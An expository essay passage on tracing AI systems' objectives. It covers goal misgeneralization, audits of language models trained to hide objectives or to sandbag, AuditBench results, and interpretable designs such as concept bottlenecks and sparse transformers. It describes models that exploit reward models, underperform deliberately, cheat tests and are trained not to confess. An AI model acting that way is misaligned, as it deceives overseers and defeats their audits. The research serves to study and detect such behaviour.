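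Agents missed the coin much less often after more varied training, even when only 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it wherever it was. But the researchers already knew which regularity to vary. To do the same, the designers of the heating agent would have had to notice that the cheapest hour never changed in their simulator, and to notice every other regularity in it too.

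Language models can learn proxies too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was A. The labels were right, but the model learned to choose answers by position. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it behave badly across many subjects. An overseer who read only those examples would have little reason to expect this.

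### One objective or many tendencies

The CoinRun agent's policy network had learned to move right, while its critic had learned to value a location, so the natural description that the agent "wants" to reach the end of the level leaves out a difference between its parts. The agent also missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin must have had some influence on its behavior. Leela's policy and value heads similarly differ over sacrifices.

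Some trained systems may therefore have no single objective, only many learned tendencies that different circumstances bring out. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, made a small language model of this kind on purpose. They trained Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Every question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The model behaved as a mixture:

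P(response) = w × P(response | Alice) + (1 − w) × P(response | Bob)

At first, w was about 0.5 and the model answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly under either label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, using only questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training had mainly changed which character answered, but an overseer who looked only at the training scores would have seen the rise in accuracy and missed the fall.

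Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which training can change only the weights of the mixture. Tendencies that earn less reward than the best ones fade. Among tendencies that earn the same reward, the one that started with the most weight gains on the others, so the outcome depends on what the model was like before training.

The researchers built the mixture themselves, so their experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is. If a system is a collection of tendencies, an overseer can't predict its behaviour by finding a single objective, and has to find out which tendency appears in which circumstances. But many separate behaviours can also serve a common purpose, which an overseer would miss if she only listed them.

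### Blind audits by human teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could uncover a language model's hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a model they trained to exploit the errors of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies.

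Three teams with full access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a fourth team without full access did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. This is encouraging, but because they received the weights and the data together, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped. Outside auditors seldom have access to either the weights or the training data.

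The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Investigators had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below their ability on tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were honest models with odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three honest models and missed a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

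The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But they also raised false alarms over the honest models' odd habits, and the investigators couldn't tell which readings to trust. There were too few models to estimate a reliable error rate for any method.

### AuditBench

Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI investigator to examine 56 models, most of them subtler than a model that misbehaves all the time. Each model had one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers implanted each behaviour by training some models on sample conversations and others on documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

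The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the implanted behaviour:

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
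| Chat and a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best black-box tool used another language model to write many varied prompts, then showed the investigator all the responses. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

The averages combine widely different results. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents. On the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring is also generous, because someone auditing a real system would have no answer key and would still have to find out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

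### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

A tool could reveal good evidence of a hidden behaviour without helping the investigator find that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons why it occurs.

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the black-box tools, it never tried it.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When it had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and many of those questions were about ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the implanted behaviour. The tool for honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

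In the remaining cases, the investigator saw the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed a strong clue, features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. An investigator with a list of features still has to think of a hypothesis, which is much harder than checking one.

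The same tool can help a lot when its clue leads to an obvious question. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It did so in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. A more capable investigator, or a person, might therefore get more out of white-box tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

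The measured result can also depend on what the auditor is given. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether models would cheat on impossible coding tasks, scoring the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model records of the tested model's earlier behaviour, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only a summary of the benchmark behind those records produced most of the increase. When they instead gave it a real program as inspiration, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing. The tested models were the same throughout, so an overseer can't treat a low score as a property of the model alone.

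Tools have improved since AuditBench appeared. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own. When these weights are added to a new model, they often make it describe a behaviour that was not in their training data. An investigator with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of AuditBench runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool tested. *WaXup* (2026) reports further gains on smaller AuditBench models from a version of the tool that is less prone to memorising its training examples.

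Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 audit. With the adapter, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But the answers never disclosed the objective behind all these behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models. An overseer would have a useful list of 16 tendencies but would still have to work out what they had in common.

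### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers implant behaviours because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to objectives that arise by accident, which could be easier or harder to detect.

Implanted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a behaviour that develops throughout training may be more spread out. This doubt applies to Wu and Che's success with white-box tools. They planted toy objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, in two small models and looked for features that a set of reference models couldn't account for. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs, but a dessert brand that no reference model had been trained on should stand out.

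Implanted behaviours may also be harder to find than those a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that had come to underperform deliberately for its own reasons might reveal them in its chain of thought, but it might equally adapt to the investigation and become harder to catch.

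Some models may barely show the behaviour they were trained to hide, so an investigator who reports nothing unusual may be right. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) experimented on seven of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen. They selected models by how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour compared with the original Qwen model.

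Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had implanted. They retrained a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the tendency will pick it up more easily. They then measured:

recovered share = strength of the behaviour after limited training ÷ strength after full training

One open-weight Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. Other researchers had found this with a large automated search for prompts, which found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the parameters retrained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished a Gemma model that expresses apparent distress in long conversations from two models that don't.

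These are some of the few results on natural behaviours, and they agree with what was already known about the models. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before she can write examples of it. The method tests for a tendency but doesn't explain what purpose, if any, it serves.

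## Does the family decide how traceable a system is?

An auditor usually has to work with a system that someone else has already trained, but if the building manager hasn't bought hers yet, she can still choose. The traditional advice is to choose by family, picking rules or a Bayesian network if she will have to explain the system's decisions and a neural network if she cares more about accuracy.

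### The loan example and the 2013 survey

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a well-known argument for this advice in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. However, the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

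Luke Muehlhauser quoted this example in his 2013 survey of transparency for MIRI. He called it a common view that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones, and that decision trees and Bayesian networks are more transparent than neural networks. He also quoted Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that the methods that predict best are usually hard to interpret and that interpretable ones usually predict less well.

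The loan example is easy to trace partly because of the application form. The auditor understands "previous address" because the form has a box for it, and a neural network that reads the same form has the same named inputs. If she suspected that the network relied on the address, she could change it on a few hundred applications and count how many decisions changed. With the tree, she doesn't need to suspect a variable first, because she can list every variable it uses. The list helps less if the tree has thousands of branches and most of them involve the address.

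Muehlhauser himself questioned whether the common ranking would hold for larger systems. He thought a system of 200 rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he was less sure about 100,000 of each, since a user can at least query the network for the probability of any variable. Rules can also conflict, and someone might have to check 19,900 pairs among 200 rules, or about five billion among 100,000. But large Bayesian networks can be too slow to query exactly, and Muehlhauser added that one with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

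He also asked whether these families were the right categories, since an engineer can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network. Similarly, Zhang and Darwiche's program turns a Bayesian network into a logical circuit that makes the same classifications.

His last doubt was about how much transparency comes from the system and how much from the tools for inspecting it. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988 partly because its missile system had an unclear display.

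Researchers have since built many systems that combine features of several families. These make it possible to see what happens to traceability when, for example, researchers add named variables to a neural network or remove them from a Bayesian network.

### Naming the variables in advance

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts named concepts and then bases its decision on those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models by giving one layer one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

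In the heating network, the first part could estimate the degrees of frost and the number of open windows from the week's readings. The second part could then use a short formula:

heat = 30 + 3 × degrees of frost + 5 × open windows

With 10 degrees of frost and 6 open windows, the forecast is 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 kilowatt-hours, the figure that made the scheduler start the heat pump early. The manager can now see that open windows account for a third of the forecast. If she knows all the windows are shut, she can enter 0 and get a forecast of 60.

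Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour:

| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
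| Bottleneck, second part trained on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, but it reduced it somewhat on the bird photos. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers corrected some of the concepts the model had predicted wrongly, as a radiologist might.

They also trained linear probes to find the bird attributes inside a standard network. The probes were wrong about 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models. Building the variables in worked better in this test than looking for them afterwards, though better tools might narrow the difference.

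The manager still can't read how the first part counted the windows. Someone also has to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 had used the same collection of bird photographs, although some of its labels are wrong or missing.

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some software built around language models has the same design. The model answers fixed questions, and a developer's rule turns the answers into an action. The heating agent could answer "Is frost likely?" and "Has a tenant complained?" before a rule decided whether to start the pump. The manager could then check whether the rule used the complaint, which she couldn't tell from the agent's chain of thought.

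A readable rule can also magnify errors in the concepts. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' tests, a model checks completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If the model misjudges each of them independently 1 per cent of the time, it will reject this share of valid boards:

1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24 per cent

The rule is perfectly clear, but almost a quarter of valid boards fail it.

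### Information that leaks past the names

The heating network's estimate of open windows can be a fraction. Suppose the building needs an extra 2 kilowatt-hours on Mondays. The network could learn to report 6.4 windows instead of 6 on Mondays, because the formula turns the extra 0.4 into 2 kilowatt-hours. Researchers call this leakage, and it would lead the manager to attribute the whole forecast to windows when part of it was due to the day.

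In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how easily estimates of one thing can leak information about another. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to estimate the probability that each remaining digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, though it was never either. A second network used only these two probabilities to judge whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. The probabilities reflected how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5, which gave clues to what the digit really was. The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, so training for that task didn't cause the leak.

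Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two had an AUROC of 0.875. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the third fact.

An overseer can test for this leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a 2025 paper on concept quality, compares how well a simple classifier does with the true concepts and with the model's predicted ones. If the classifier does better with the predicted concepts, they contain information beyond what their names suggest. Rounding every concept to yes or no reduces the leak, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an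 image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird attributes, a strict bottleneck model identified 47.6 per cent of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3 per cent. The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised mistakes that remained after every concept had been corrected. For each species, about 4.3 of its five largest weights matched the strict model's, almost as many as two strict models shared.

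That is a good argument for using the leaky model to identify birds. It is less persuasive for someone who has to trace a decision, because the five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contributed in total. The extra 26 points of accuracy came from information that the 22 named concepts don't cover, and an overseer can't tell from the concepts which identifications that information determined.

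### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach leaves the variables unnamed but removes most of the connections between them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, as it might under superposition.

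The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model has to produce the matching closing mark.

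A second circuit counts brackets to detect whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.1, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model would miss the outer list in the longer text. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, and the full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An attribution graph for one input couldn't have supported that prediction.

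*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models were both more capable and more readable, but the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day, even though the researchers had chosen circuits that looked simple. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so even this circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task.

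Constraining only one part of a network to make it readable can move the hard-to-read information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier design called SoLU, which made neurons compete so that each would specialise. More neurons came to represent a single concept, but the network also kept other features at very low activations, and a later rescaling step amplified them again. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, where information also gets past a restriction meant to make the network readable.

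Restricting attention seems to reduce performance less. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have retrained existing language models so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to that of the original models, and the attribution graphs became simpler.

### Policies short enough to print

In reinforcement-learning agents, engineers can replace the neural network with a policy that a person can read. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree plays the game, and VIPER labels each state it reaches with the action the network would take, then trains a new tree on those labeled states. VIPER gives more weight to states where, according to the network's values, a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward.

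Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their decision trees never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Proofs like these are much harder for a large neural network. But the trees were given positions and speeds as input rather than the pixels on the screen.

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, produce rules without a neural network to imitate. Their program starts with 200 random lists of if–then rules, tries them out, then recombines and alters the best. It scores each list by:

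fitness = average reward − λ × number of conditions

A larger λ favours shorter lists. The researchers compared the results with a deep Q-network (DQN) on three standard exercises:

| Exercise | Numbers in each state | Rule list's reward | Deep Q-network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 2 | −88.7 | −108.2 |
| Swing up a two-part pendulum | 6 | −75.1 | −94.2 |

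The rule for the pole is to push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular speed is above −0.30, and otherwise to push left. The neural network for the same exercise has more than 30,000 parameters.

The valley policy has five rules, but anyone who reads them can shorten it. The third rule applies mainly to positions beyond the finish. The fifth can never apply, because the rules before it already cover every position. The other three rules amount almost exactly to "push in the direction the car is already moving".

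Reading the pendulum policy also reveals a mistake in how Shahnazari and colleagues explain it. They assign each of its three rules a role, such as building up speed, but in the standard version of this exercise only the second has any effect. The first requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible, and the third gives the same action as the default. An overseer can check an explanation like this in a few minutes with a printed policy, but would find it far harder with 30,000 weights.

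The rewards are weaker evidence than they look. Shahnazari and colleagues describe single typical runs, and they took the neural network's score for the valley when it first passed the mark for success, so more training might have improved it. The exercises are also tiny, with at most six physical quantities in each state and two or three actions for the agent. The building has 31 thermometers, hourly prices and tenants who open windows, and these results don't show that five rules could heat it well. With camera images, a rule about one pixel would mean nothing to a reader.

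A printed policy can also contain less information than the agent it replaces. VIPER uses the network's values to train the tree, but the finished tree gives only actions. The manager could follow every branch but could no longer see how close the choice between actions had been.

### Bayesian networks with neural parts

A Bayesian network can also contain a neural network. Suppose the risk of a cold room depends on ten yes-or-no variables. The full table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and the manager doesn't have records for every combination. An engineer could train a small neural network to supply the probabilities. With eight hidden units, the neural network would have 97 weights and offsets.

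The arrows in the graph would still show which variables can affect which, so the manager could use d-separation. She could also print all 1,024 probabilities by running the small network on every combination of inputs. If one of the inputs were a camera image, there would be far too many possible images to do this. In that case, the engineer could have a neural network estimate from the image the probability that the window is open and pass it to the rest of the graph. The manager would then have a named variable to check, as in a concept bottleneck.

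The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, keeps very little of what makes ASIA readable. It is formally a Bayesian network, with an arrow from a set of hidden variables to the data, but the hidden variables have no names and a neural network replaces the probability table. Knowing only that it is a Bayesian network would therefore give an overseer almost no help in tracing it.

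### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability do not generally conflict. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning).

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts whose formula is secret. She argues that this is possible because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and a large enough set of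 good models probably includes a readable one. She also objects to explaining a complex model with a simpler one afterwards, because a completely faithful explanation would make the same predictions as the original and could replace it.

Her claim is about tables, and neural networks have improved even there. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. This is evidence against assuming that a simple model will always perform as well. But an average over many datasets may not hold for a particular one. A lender can train both kinds of model and measure the difference before deciding whether it is worth losing the ability to read the rules.

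The concept bottlenecks suggest when to expect a difference in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set of concepts complete if the original input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known. The knee concepts were nearly complete, because radiologists use them directly to assign the grade, and the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The 22 bird attributes were far from complete, and the strict model's accuracy was 26 points lower. People usually choose the columns of a table because they expect them to matter, which would explain why Rudin's claim holds better for tables than for photographs.

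A restriction can even help when data are scarce. On the knee images, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models reached the standard network's accuracy with far fewer training images. The sparse transformers, by contrast, have no list of concepts that could be complete or incomplete, and making them readable takes extra computation on every task.

### The properties that matter

These cases support Muehlhauser's doubt about the categories. A variational autoencoder is a Bayesian network that an overseer can hardly read, while a concept bottleneck is a neural network whose final step she may be able to check by hand. Knowing whether a system has named variables is therefore more useful to her than knowing its family, as long as she also tests whether the names are accurate.

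Variable names are of limited use if too many variables interact. Each rule in a base of 100,000 may be clear by itself, but a person can't check all the ways the rules might combine. In the sparse transformers, by contrast, variables that started without names became easier to identify once each had only a few connections.

Separate parts let an overseer check one step without understanding the rest. The manager can compare the estimated number of open windows with the actual number, then check the heating formula on its own. Leakage undermines both checks, because the estimate then also gives the formula information that she can't see. Training the second part on true concepts prevents it from learning to use this information, but raised the error on the birds from 19.9 to 24.0 per cent.

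None of this shows the system's objective. BASIL's fitness formula is written down, but the finished rules don't contain it, so someone who reads "push in the direction the car is moving" has to guess the purpose of pushing. An influence diagram contains its objective, and an engineer can add a utility node to a system whose other parts are neural networks.

The manager could therefore ask for a system that combines families. A neural network would estimate frost and the number of open windows, a short formula would use those estimates to calculate the heat each room needs, and a utility node would weigh a cold room against the price of electricity. She still couldn't trace how the network had arrived at six open windows, but she could check the estimate by counting them.
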